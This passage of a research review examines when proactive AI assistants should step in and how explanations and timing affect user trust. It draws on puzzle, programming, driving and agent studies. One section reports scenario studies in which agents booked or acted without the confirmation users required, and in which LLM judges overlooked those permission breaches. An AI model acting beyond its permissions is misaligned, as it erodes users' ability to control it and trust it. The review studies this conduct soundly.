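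The AI alone could not finish the 55-move puzzle on the $3 budget, since even at 5.5 cents a move the solution would have cost $3.03. A player with a perfectly steady pace could not have gained from using the AI on this puzzle. Finishing alone required a useful move every 5.45 seconds, and at that speed the player's own moves cost less than the AI's. A slower steady player would have run out of money with or without help.

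The timing of help mattered because real players speed up and slow down. Suppose a player needs 3 seconds for each of 35 easy moves and 15 seconds for each of 20 hard ones. Alone, they would need 405 seconds and fail. If the AI made the 20 hard moves, the puzzle would cost $2.25 and the player would keep 75 cents. If it made 20 of the easy moves instead, the puzzle would cost $4.65, which is worse than having no help, even though every AI move would still be correct.

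Players could not plan this well because they did not know how long the solution was or how long they would be stuck. The Timer also charged them for the wait, so with a ten-second setting, six AI moves cost about 46 cents instead of 36. The Button avoided that charge, but players had to notice they were stuck and decide to ask for help.

### Requests and pauses

When a user asks for help, the assistant hardly needs to guess whether they want it. But users can't ask about problems they haven't noticed, such as the silent defects in the programming experiment, and they may not know what to ask for.

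Idle time is the simplest alternative, and the Button group's behaviour gives it some support, because players had usually been idle for a while before they asked for help. Luo and colleagues found that the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92 per cent of the pauses between a player's own actions in the same puzzle.

An assistant needs the reverse probability, that someone who has been still for a while wants help. Suppose a player pauses 60 times between moves and asks for help after six of those pauses. Three of those six pauses would be longer than the typical pause before a request, and so would five of the ordinary pauses. An assistant that stepped in once a pause reached that typical length would be welcome in three cases out of eight, just above the one-third threshold in the first example. If the player asked for help only twice, it would be welcome in one case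 out of six.

Programmers disliked help triggered by idle time. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students each wrote three small programs with three versions of an assistant. One version helped only when asked. The other two also offered help unprompted at certain moments, including after 30 seconds without editing or cursor movement. Students said they were usually working through a design or a problem during these pauses, which the researchers had hoped would be times of low mental effort. If they got stuck, they preferred to ask for help themselves.

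Preferences also depended on how people worked. In the Rush Hour control group, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves said they would want help on request, while 5 of the 9 who relied on trial and error preferred help after failed attempts. These people had never used the assistant, but some people who had used it wanted the version they hadn't been given. One Button user suggested that the AI step in after a period without a decision, and a Timer user thought a button would have been better.

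The normal length of a pause also depends on the task. Ten seconds without a move could be long on a beginner's puzzle but normal on an advanced one. Timer users could not adjust for this, because they chose their setting before they saw the puzzle. LookOut's delay suited the task better because it grew with the length of the email.

### Natural breaks in the work

Interruptions generally do less harm between parts of a task than in the middle of one, because people have less to keep in mind between parts. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested this with 15 professional developers who used a proactive assistant in their normal work for five days. The assistant offered to improve their code after they committed changes (saved finished work to the project's history), gave it a vague request, or rejected an edit it had proposed.

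The table shows how often users took up these offers, together with the three most successful triggers in the students' experiment. Kuo and colleagues counted an offer as taken up when the developer opened it. Pu and colleagues required a further step, such as using the code or replying, so the rates can be compared only within each study.

| What the user had just done | Study | Offers taken up (%) |
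|---|---|---|
| Pasted several lines of code | Pu and colleagues | 73 |
| Written a comment in the code | Pu and colleagues | 69 |
| Run the program | Pu and colleagues | 67 |
| Committed changes | Kuo and colleagues | 52 |
| Given the AI a vague request | Kuo and colleagues | 46 |
| Rejected an AI edit | Kuo and colleagues | 31 |

These rates are rough estimates of the probability in Horvitz's rule. With the values from the first example, an assistant could justify acting by itself after a commit but not after a rejected edit. The developers' assistant only showed a small notice, which is closer to asking, and all three moments would meet the example's lower threshold for questions. But even a small question can annoy users who have just rejected the assistant's edit. Developers dismissed 62 per cent of the notices that followed a rejected edit, and one compared them to advertising.

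That annoyance also makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to timing. The assistant reviewed finished work after a commit, but followed up on its own failure after a rejected edit. Developers may have dismissed these follow-ups because they had lost patience with the AI rather than because they were in the middle of something. To separate the two explanations, Kuo and colleagues would have had to make the same suggestion at both moments. They also observed few people, and the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so those who stayed may have liked the assistant more than those who left.

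Good timing is not enough if the message isn't useful. The students' assistant also sent messages when they finished a block of code, a natural break, but students ignored about half of them. Many of the messages only said that the code was complete and asked whether the student needed anything else.

Pu and colleagues report that 18 of 55 disruptions (33 per cent) occurred while students were writing code they had already planned, more than at any other stage. That stage also accounted for 38 per cent of all interactions with the AI, so its disruption rate was slightly below average. Debugging accounted for 26 per cent of interactions but only 7 per cent of disruptions. The other stages, such as designing, examining and tidying code, together had about 35 per cent of interactions and 60 per cent of disruptions. Their higher rate fits the students' complaints about idle time, since someone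 who is designing or reading code may type very little while thinking hard.

An experiment by Kuang and colleagues (2024), which Luo and colleagues summarise, varied timing more directly. People looked for usability problems in a product with help from a conversational assistant, partly operated by a human, that made suggestions before, during or after a possible problem. Timing did not significantly affect overall performance, but people preferred suggestions that came immediately after the problem. By then they had seen the evidence themselves, which may have made the suggestions easier to judge.

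### Inferring what the user needs

An assistant can also combine several signals to estimate whether someone needs help, as LookOut did with the words in an email. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) splits the decision into two steps. An event prompts the system to check whether help might be relevant, and more specific conditions then determine whether to offer help and what to offer. For example, the end of a paragraph could trigger a check, but the assistant would speak only if the paragraph contradicted an earlier one. A second step like this would have prevented many of the empty messages students received after finishing a block of code.

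*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of 18 users in which timing accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in whether people accepted help. Users considered some moments appropriate, such as after they had expressed frustration, and others inappropriate, such as the middle of a task. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at the appropriate moments. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the users themselves judged which moments were appropriate, and someone who likes a suggestion is probably more forgiving of its timing.

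A system can also infer the wrong intention from what people do. The students' assistant treated a new comment in the code as a possible request for help, and students accepted most of the resulting offers. But one student said they wrote comments as notes to themselves and would have found a response distracting. Some students also selected text out of habit to focus on it, and the assistant treated the selection as a sign that they wanted an explanation or a check for errors.

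### Useful help that people did not want

People can do better with an assistant they would rather not have. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard proactive version displayed as many as three one-line suggestions in the chat panel, which students could expand or ignore. It waited for a short pause in their work and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions, but responded immediately when their code produced an error. A second version could also preview its changes in the code. A third, persistent version waited only 5 seconds between rounds and displayed as many as five suggestions.

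| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat (%) | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 | 90 |
| With preview | 12 | 80 |
| Persistent | 12 | 47 |

All three versions significantly increased the number of tests passed, but fewer than half of the students preferred the persistent one. Students called it distracting and annoying. They also seemed to open more of its suggestions and copy fewer than with the standard version, although neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues had removed some guidance from the persistent version's prompts, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent.

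The standard version shows that short pauses can work as a trigger when an unwanted suggestion causes little disruption. A closed line of text in a side panel is easy to ignore, whereas the assistant in the other student experiment could send messages or change the code in the editor itself. In Horvitz's terms, the side panel's designers had lowered $C$, so they could tolerate being wrong about $p$ more often.

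The gain in tests passed is weaker evidence for letting the system start the help, because only the proactive versions could see the student's code. One student said the ordinary chat assistant was "pretty useless" because it had no context. An assistant that could see the code but waited for a request might have done just as well.

Pu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect, because all their versions used the same model and basic instructions. They found no significant difference in completion time, which averaged just under 17 minutes. Students found the proactive versions more disruptive. On a seven-point scale, average disruption was 1.6 for the version that responded only when prompted and 4.6 for a proactive version that gave no visible sign of where it was working. The average was 3.8 for a proactive version with a visible cursor for the AI and conversations attached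 to parts of the code, but this was not significantly lower than 4.6.

Proactive help can remind people of things they have forgotten, which a better chat assistant might not do. Chen and colleagues told the students to write tests for their code. On the system-building tasks, 13 per cent of the programs written with ordinary chat included tests, compared with 33 per cent of those written with proactive help.

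### Going further than the user asked

An assistant that has found a good moment to help still has to decide how much to do, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) call intervention depth in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. It can prepare something in the background, suggest it to the user, or carry it out without asking. In September 2026, Oh, Do and colleagues reported a study in which 30 students and professionals read scenarios about such agents and judged them from the user's point of view.

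In one scenario, a user taking a language class wants an agent to book review sessions and has told it to get confirmation every time. One agent makes a perfect booking without asking, while another asks first but leaves the meaning of one phrase out of its notes. In 68.3 per cent of comparisons from scenarios like this, where the user wanted to approve each action, participants chose the agent that asked, even though its work was incomplete.

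The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. Participants chose between an agent that followed this instruction but did incomplete work and one that asked unnecessarily but did the work perfectly. They chose the agent that followed the instruction only 15.0 per cent of the time. Participants would accept a flaw in the work to avoid an unauthorised action, but rarely to avoid an unnecessary question.

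Horvitz's rule can account for this by assigning unauthorised actions a larger penalty that includes lost trust. If lost trust raises $C$ from 5 to 10 in the first example, the threshold for acting rises from one third to one half.

Oh and colleagues had participants read logs of a simulated week and rate their trust in an agent from 1 to 5 at three points. The agent's work was always correct, but it did not always respect the user's wishes about when to ask. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting those wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back. When the agent respected the wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as highly appropriate, at 4.71.

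Trust also fell when the agent kept asking needless questions. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked two more times after the user had told it not to. So the preference for too little intervention over too much has limits.

The fall in trust can be rational even though every result was correct, because an agent that ignores an instruction about a calendar entry may ignore one about a payment. Users have good reason to trust the agent's work as much as before but to trust it less to stay within its permissions. Lee and See meant this kind of distinction by functional specificity. A single trust rating can't show whether participants made it.

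The slow recovery is harder to interpret because participants read about a whole week in a few minutes and lost nothing when the agent misbehaved. People who use an agent in daily life might forgive it after a month of good behaviour, or might never notice the unauthorised booking.

Oh and colleagues also asked about help that the agent prepares while the user is away. Participants would accept correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7 per cent of cases, but would accept overnight help in 97.8 per cent, even if they had to correct it in the morning. The study deliberately made the immediate help unattractive. In one scenario, it used 6 of the user's 10 remaining AI credits when an urgent job application needed 8. A better test removed these conflicts and left only a ten-minute review, and participants still preferred overnight help in 64.4 per cent of cases. One who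 preferred immediate help pointed out that they could not redirect an agent while they were asleep.

Current agents are not very good at this kind of scheduling. Oh and colleagues tested nine language models in simulations where the agent had to do an urgent task first and put off a competing one. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time, while all the others were below 20 per cent. It also matched the user's preferred intervention depth only 52.4 per cent of the time. Language models that rated the agents on the user's behalf still gave Claude Opus 5 high trust scores. Their ratings were much more closely related to the quality of the work than to respect for the user's preferences, so a developer who replaced human testers with such models could miss the behaviour that bothered people most.

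### Calibration or satisfaction

Well-timed help is clearly more popular, but it may not improve calibration. Suppose users accept 20 per cent of an assistant's suggestions at bad moments and 60 per cent at good ones, and that 70 per cent of the suggestions are right. If better timing has the same effect on right and wrong suggestions, then out of every 100, users accept 42 right ones instead of 14, but also 18 wrong ones instead of 6. Like an explanation, better timing improves calibration only if it widens the gap between the rates at which users accept right and wrong suggestions.

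None of these studies measured that gap. The developers decided whether to open a suggestion before seeing it, so the 52 per cent rate after commits shows only that they were willing to look. Only 27 per cent of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. Looking at suggestions without assuming they are right may be sensible, but Kuo and colleagues did not collect the code, to protect the developers' privacy, so they could not check which suggestions were right. Chen and colleagues found that students who disliked the proactive suggestions complained about relevance and never mentioned correctness.

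Both programming studies treat speed as a sign that timely help is easier to understand. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy code the assistant had offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds for code they had requested. For the students, the time spent interpreting each response fell from 34.5 seconds to less than 20. But the code the developers saw also differed, since 42 per cent of what they had requested consisted of examples they would have to adapt, compared with 15 per cent of what the assistant had offered. People may also decide faster because they check less. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect as on those where they missed it.

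Proactive help may make checking harder over time. Nine of the 18 students came to rely on the AI to write the code while they reviewed it, and some felt they understood the program less. One noticed paying less attention to what the AI was writing. An assistant that never interrupts at a bad moment could encourage this inattention, because nothing prompts the user to look closely.

Timing could still plausibly improve calibration in two ways. First, when help arrives at a natural break, people have attention to spare for checking it. One developer said that after a commit they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Second, when help arrives after users have tried the problem, they can compare it with their own answer, as in the experiments where people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice.

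Rejections caused by bad timing can also look like distrust. Developers who tried an early version of the assistant said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. Better timing could therefore lead people to accept more correct suggestions without changing their opinion of the assistant.

To test this directly, researchers could offer the same suggestions, some of them wrong, either at natural breaks or in the middle of tasks, choosing the moment at random. If people accepted more of the right suggestions at breaks without accepting more of the wrong ones, timing would have improved calibration. If they accepted more of both, users would need to be more careful with the better-timed assistant.

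## Explanation and timing combined

An experiment testing the puzzle researchers' claim that help must be both well timed and understandable would have to vary both the timing of the help and how understandable it is. Most of the relevant experiments have varied only when the explanation comes, not when the help comes. An assistant can help at the right moment but explain itself too late, or it can clearly explain help that the user didn't want at that moment.

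### Before or after the action

The most direct evidence comes from self-driving cars. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, and participants could not take the wheel. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or stopping for a police car.

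On one drive the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each manoeuvre seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the explanation came within a second after the manoeuvre. On the fourth, the car asked for permission and did nothing if the participant refused. After each drive, participants rated their trust, anxiety and mental workload, and how much they liked the car.

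Participants trusted the car most when the explanation came first. Their trust was significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a late explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

Du and colleagues also averaged the trust ratings for early and late explanations, and this average was not significantly higher than the rating for no explanation (p = 0.482). They conclude that explaining is not enough and that the car has to explain before it acts. The average is a poor test of whether explanations matter, because it combines early explanations, which worked, with late ones, which apparently did not. But it does suggest that a researcher who had tested only late explanations would have found them useless.

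The comparison has some problems. According to the published list, the two kinds of drive had different events. On the drive with early explanations, the car slowed down for an oversized vehicle, while on the drive with late ones, it changed lanes because a truck had stopped abruptly. The second event may be more alarming regardless of the explanation. The trust questionnaire also covered how well participants could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment. Seven seconds' notice makes behaviour more predictable by definition, so part of the rise in trust may only show that people heard the messages.

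The early messages also announced what the car was about to do as well as giving a reason, whereas a late message could give only a reason. In Le Goff and colleagues' aircraft experiments, announcing the next action without any reason was enough to make people more accepting. Du and colleagues did not test a drive with announcements alone, so the reasons may have contributed little.

Earlier driving experiments mostly agree with Du and colleagues' results. Koo and colleagues (2015) gave drivers a reason for the car's action, a description of the action, or both, always before the car acted. Drivers felt most positive with the reason alone, but they drove most safely with both and least safely with the description alone. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, note that the combination also increased negative feelings. In a later experiment, Koo and colleagues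 (2016) found that advance explanations lowered anxiety and raised drivers' alertness and sense of control. Du and colleagues suggest that they saw no drop in anxiety because their participants did none of the driving.

Haspiel and colleagues (2018) also found that explanations given before the action led to more trust than explanations given after it, but six of the seven researchers were also on Du's team, so this is not really independent support.

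Körber and colleagues (2018) explained to drivers why the car had asked them to take over, but only after they had done so. Drivers felt they understood the system better, but they did not trust it significantly more. If people distrusted automation mainly because they could not understand it, trust should have risen too. One null result can't rule out a small effect, but it is a reason to measure understanding and trust separately.

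In Du and colleagues' experiment, the car always acted sensibly and at a sensible moment. The experiment therefore shows that timing affects the value of an explanation, but it doesn't show whether well-timed help needs one. It also can't show whether early explanations improve calibration, because the car made no mistakes for participants to catch.

### Asking for permission

Participants rated the car lower when it asked for permission than when it simply explained and acted, and they found it less intelligent (p = 0.041). Du and colleagues had expected asking to produce the most trust, because it gives the user both advance notice and a veto. They suggest that a car that asks may look as if it can't decide for itself.

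Another possible explanation is the wording of the requests. One of the three was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which showed participants that the car was having trouble detecting the lane lines. No message on the other drives revealed such a weakness. The veto also mattered little in some cases, since few people would refuse to pull over for a police siren.

At the end, participants ranked the four drives by how much they had trusted the car. They ranked the drive in which the car asked for permission about as high as the one with the early explanation (p = 0.308) and higher than the one with the late explanation. The questionnaire covered competence, reliability and similar qualities, while the ranking let participants use their own idea of trust. Perhaps they thought the car was less capable when it asked for permission but felt safer with it.

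Oh and colleagues found that people strongly preferred an agent that asked first, but only when the user had told it to ask. Nobody in the simulator had given that instruction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether it should have acted and whether the result is correct. Asking for permission settles whether the agent may act, but does little for correctness unless the user can also tell whether the proposed action is a good one.

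### Which actions need explaining

Even if early explanations help, people don't seem to need one for everything a car does. Shen and colleagues had 18 people watch 38 short driving clips as if they were passengers and rate how much each clip needed an explanation, from 1 to 10. The average rating ranged from 2.27 for one clip to 8.22 for another. People also disagreed about the same clip, with a typical standard deviation of about 3 points, though they agreed most about near-crashes. Participants whom the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18 per cent lower than those classed as cautious.

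*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* describes a similar result from a real road, where passengers preferred explanations in risky traffic to continuous commentary. That 2024 review also warns that constant explanations can overload drivers. But the explanations people ask for may not make them trust a car more. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites an experiment in which giving reasons produced the most trust when people perceived little risk.

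Preferences for detail may differ too much for any one setting to suit everyone. For *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) asked people in a small workshop to design a display for a self-driving car. Some wanted a minimal display that alerted them only in emergencies, and others wanted to see everything the car was processing. The researchers then showed 206 drivers pictures of one display or the other. They conclude that the amount of information influenced trust, but their preliminary results are correlations between questionnaires and do not compare the two displays.

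### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

An assistant could use the user's current level of trust, instead of the traffic, to decide when to explain. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent in a version that overstated its confidence.

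With no intervention, doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and the rate of switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions by trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between people and between decisions. Their results therefore do not necessarily contradict the weak correlations between trust and reliance in other research.

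Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add a short argument for its answer whenever a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. Each type of explanation reduced the errors it was meant to reduce. Giving the same explanations on every problem worked less well, and constant supporting arguments even made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who saw an argument every time had seen too many misleading ones to take the next one seriously.

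To check that they were not just trading one error for another, they added the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that people accepted. In the notation used earlier, this total is

$$(1-a_R)+a_W=1-(a_R-a_W)$$

so it can fall only if the gap between accepting right and wrong advice widens. In a test with a real language model, at moments of very low or very high trust, the total fell from 83.5 to 68.2 per cent. The gap therefore grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points, which is an improvement in judgment as well as in willingness to accept advice.

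Some of these gains may have come from waiting, because participants who received a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a pause by itself only at high trust, where ten seconds to consider the advice reduced over-reliance. At low trust, they tried showing a ten-second message before the advice saying that the AI was thinking, but it did not help. However, the wait can't explain why occasional arguments worked better than constant ones, because both came with it.

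The other problem also affected the adjusted puzzle ratings. The main tests compare moments of low or high trust across the groups, but the explanations could have changed who reached those levels of trust and when. Comparing all the disagreements between user and AI largely avoids this problem. The adaptive explanations mostly did better in that comparison too, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

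This method would be hard to use in an ordinary assistant, because users don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate correlated with users' actual ratings at only about 0.5. Low trust is also sometimes correct, and an AI that argued harder whenever people doubted it would be annoying or even harmful if it were less accurate than they are. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems could respond to whether trust matches the AI's ability, not just whether trust is high or low.

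### A warning that is always on

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot to respond to that mismatch. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for its own trustworthiness and one for the user's trust, and displays a warning when they differ by more than a set amount. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks over 144 recorded steps. The researchers deliberately made some answers worse, out of the participants' view, and scored each change.

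In 16 of the 25 cases where the chatbot got worse, the user's trust score did not change. This may not reflect complacency, because about 85 per cent of the weight in each score update comes from whether the user accepted the answer, and the study doesn't establish how many of the planted flaws users could have noticed. Ding and colleagues say that the results describe their system rather than its users.

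The warnings had little visible effect. When users appeared to trust the chatbot too much, the warning told them to check its output carefully, and without any further intervention their trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. It also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps where the scores matched and no warning appeared. One likely reason is that warnings were too frequent for users to learn much from each one. By the researchers' own recalculation, the two scores were far enough apart to call for a warning on 103 of the 144 steps. All 15 sessions began with the chatbot classifying the user as too distrustful, because its starting score of 0.925 came from a general benchmark unrelated to the task.

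Extra explanation seemed to make over-trusting users trust the system even more, with their trust rising on three of four occasions. Correcting the answer closed the gap all six times, but mainly because the system raises its own score whenever it makes a correction. These are too few cases to support a general rule, but they fit the earlier evidence that more explanation is a poor way to reduce excessive trust.

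### Plans that look right

Many AI agents write out a plan before they start work. The plan serves as an explanation and comes at what should be the best time, while the user can still change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

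He and colleagues varied whether users could edit the plan and whether they could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out. In the group that could do neither, 63 people read each plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table compares their answers with how often the agent succeeded.

| Task | Trusted the plan (%) | Agent succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
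| Exchange currency | 89 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 79 | 78 |
| Book a TV repair | 90 | 44 |
| Change an alarm | 94 | 95 |
| Book flights | 87 | 98 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81 | 6 |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent, while the agent's success rate ranged from near zero to near 100 per cent. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. The plan for Japan was fine, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reading the plan carefully would not have revealed this mismatch, because the agent had not yet chosen the itinerary.

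Seeing the result helped somewhat. After the agent failed at the currency task, 52 per cent of the group still trusted the outcome, down from the 89 per cent who had trusted the plan.

Giving users more control did not make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues compared users' trust with expert ratings of the plan, and the two matched about half the time in all four groups. Some users made good plans worse. Success on the alarm task fell from 95 to 75 per cent when users could edit the plan but not the agent's actions. Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6 to 23 per cent, probably because users could compare the itinerary with the request. More involvement also took more mental effort.

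### Explaining while the user waits

Reading an explanation is less of a burden when the user has nothing better to do. Agents often take a minute or two to handle a request, and an October 2026 study examined whether people could use that time to keep up with the agent's decisions. Its first author, Kevin Pu, also led the experiment in which students disliked getting help after idle pauses.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder, but most found the agent's written reasoning hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media. Participants wanted something useful to do that they could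 easily ignore. One expected to react to a prominent suggestion with "don't tell me what to do".

The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent. It reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the unfinished work, and lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified. If someone asks for an app to organise a shared meal, for example, Sidecar might point out that the agent picked a formula for the number of dishes. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions. It can draft instructions for the agent but can't send them or change the work.

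Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each. The typical wait was just over a minute. People spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35 per cent without it. The table gives their median answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

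| Statement or measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| I made more progress while the agent was working | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
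| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |

People felt more involved, but they did not report a significantly better understanding of the agent or notice significantly more of its unrequested choices, even though the choices were listed for that purpose. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in either. Six participants described catching an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one realised in time that it was building the wrong game. Still, the ratings suggest that an interface can make people feel more involved in a task without making the AI much easier to understand.

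Mental demand doubled. Some of that effort was useful, because checking an agent's decisions takes work, as it did for the programmers who caught silent defects. But some of it went into working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the task. One participant followed up a suggestion only to see another appear, and felt caught in a loop of thinking further and further ahead. Even a well-timed explanation can be about a decision the user doesn't need explained. A designer who didn't code received notes about an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent, when she wanted to know where it had got the font and the spacing.

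The study did not measure trust, or whether people made better choices about which of the agent's decisions to accept. It compared Sidecar only with no panel at all, so the chat alone may have kept people involved. Pu and colleagues note that five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for engaging with it. Because all the help came during waits, the study can't show whether the same notes would have been less useful at a busier time.

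### The missing experiment

None of these studies crosses well-timed and badly timed help with explained and unexplained actions. Kim and colleagues came close in their course-planning experiment, which varied both whether the AI started automatically and whether there was an error to catch. But the error was a student's invalid course choice that the human adviser had missed, and participants never had to decide whether to reject a mistake by the AI.

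The Rush Hour puzzle would suit the missing experiment because a computer can check whether each move brings the solution closer. Suppose every player gets 20 interventions of a few moves each, and the program goes wrong in six of them. For half the players, it steps in after they have paused for longer than they usually do. For the other half, it steps in during a series of moves. Within each half, some players get a reason, such as which truck the program is trying to free, and others don't.

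All four groups should see a short announcement before the AI moves anything, and all should wait equally long before they can respond. Otherwise the experimenter could credit the reason with an effect of the advance notice, as may have happened in the driving simulator, or with an effect of the pause. Neither the announcement nor the waiting should use up the player's budget. The reasons must also come from the program's actual search, even when that search goes wrong, so that a player who reads the reason and looks at the board has a fair chance of spotting an error such as an overlooked truck.

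Players could keep or undo each intervention, so the main result would be the difference between how often they keep good moves and how often they keep bad ones. Players might also undo a good move because they did not want help just then, so the experimenter should sometimes ask why they undid it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes asking about trust only occasionally, such as at fixed checkpoints and after planned failures, to avoid interrupting the task. The trust questions should not cover how understandable or predictable the AI is, because if they did, explanations would raise trust scores by definition. To measure detachment, which the original experiment did not do, the experimenter could switch the AI off partway through some puzzles and count the extra moves players need to finish.

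The table shows three patterns the experiment might produce, using made-up values for the gap in percentage points. The last column shows the interaction, which is how much more a reason adds when timing is good than when it is bad.

| If explanation is | Bad timing, no reason | Bad timing, reason | Good timing, no reason | Good timing, reason | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | +30 |
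| Additive | 20 | 35 | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Redundant | 20 | 35 | 50 | 50 | −15 |

If explanation is necessary, good timing doesn't help without it. If the two are additive, each helps by the same amount with or without the other. If explanation is redundant, it may help when timing is bad but adds nothing when timing is good. A positive interaction would not be enough to show that explanation is necessary. For example, if good timing alone raised the gap from 20 to 35 and adding an explanation raised it to 60, the explanation would make good timing more valuable, but good timing would still have helped without it.

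The puzzle researchers' claim is about whether people see the AI as reliable, so testing it also requires deciding in advance what counts as seeing it that way. If the standard were an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, the original Timer group would already have met it without any explanations. Ratings can also make explanations look redundant when they aren't. If well-timed help already scores 6.5 out of 7, adding explanations can raise the score by at most half a point.

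The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. With $n$ people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, twice that of the average effect of timing or explanation. The researchers would need about 125 people per group, or 500 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation. With 22 per group, as in the original, they would have the same chance only if the interaction were about 1.2 standard deviations. The larger sample would also help to establish redundancy, which requires evidence that any benefit of explanation is small, not just a non-significant result. With 125 people per group and no observed difference between the two well-timed groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval would rule out a benefit of more than about a quarter of a standard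 deviation.

The answer could depend on the measure. Suppose players who got well-timed help with reasons rated the AI as much more reliable than everyone else did, but kept more of its bad moves as well as more of its good ones. The ratings would be good evidence that people need both timing and explanation to see an AI as a reliable tool. But the combination would also have made players more likely to accept the mistakes of an AI that was wrong in six of its 20 interventions.

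## When people treat AI as a tool and when as a collaborator

The puzzle researchers' claim is about when people see AI as a reliable tool, but people can also see it as a collaborator. A user starts a tool to carry out a plan they have already made, and is responsible for the result. A collaborator shares the plan, may act first, and takes some of the credit or blame. AI systems often combine features of both. A spam filter acts without being asked, but hardly anyone thinks of it as a collaborator. A coding agent may choose its own steps for an hour while the programmer remains responsible for the code.

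### Whose intentions the system serves

*Shift and Blend* (Rozendaal, van Beek et al., 2020) classifies objects by whether they seem to serve the user's intentions and whether they seem to have intentions of their own.

| | Seems to have no intentions of its own | Seems to have intentions of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the user's intentions | Tool | Partner |
| Does not serve them | Thing | Agent |

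"Agent" here refers only to objects that seem to pursue their own aims and not the user's, a narrower meaning than in "AI agent".

People can experience the same object in more than one of these ways. Rozendaal and colleagues interviewed six visually impaired people and a trainer about guide dogs. One person called his dog an extra sense organ. The trainer described holding a dog back to show that it was not doing "what I hired you to do", which sounds more like managing an employee.

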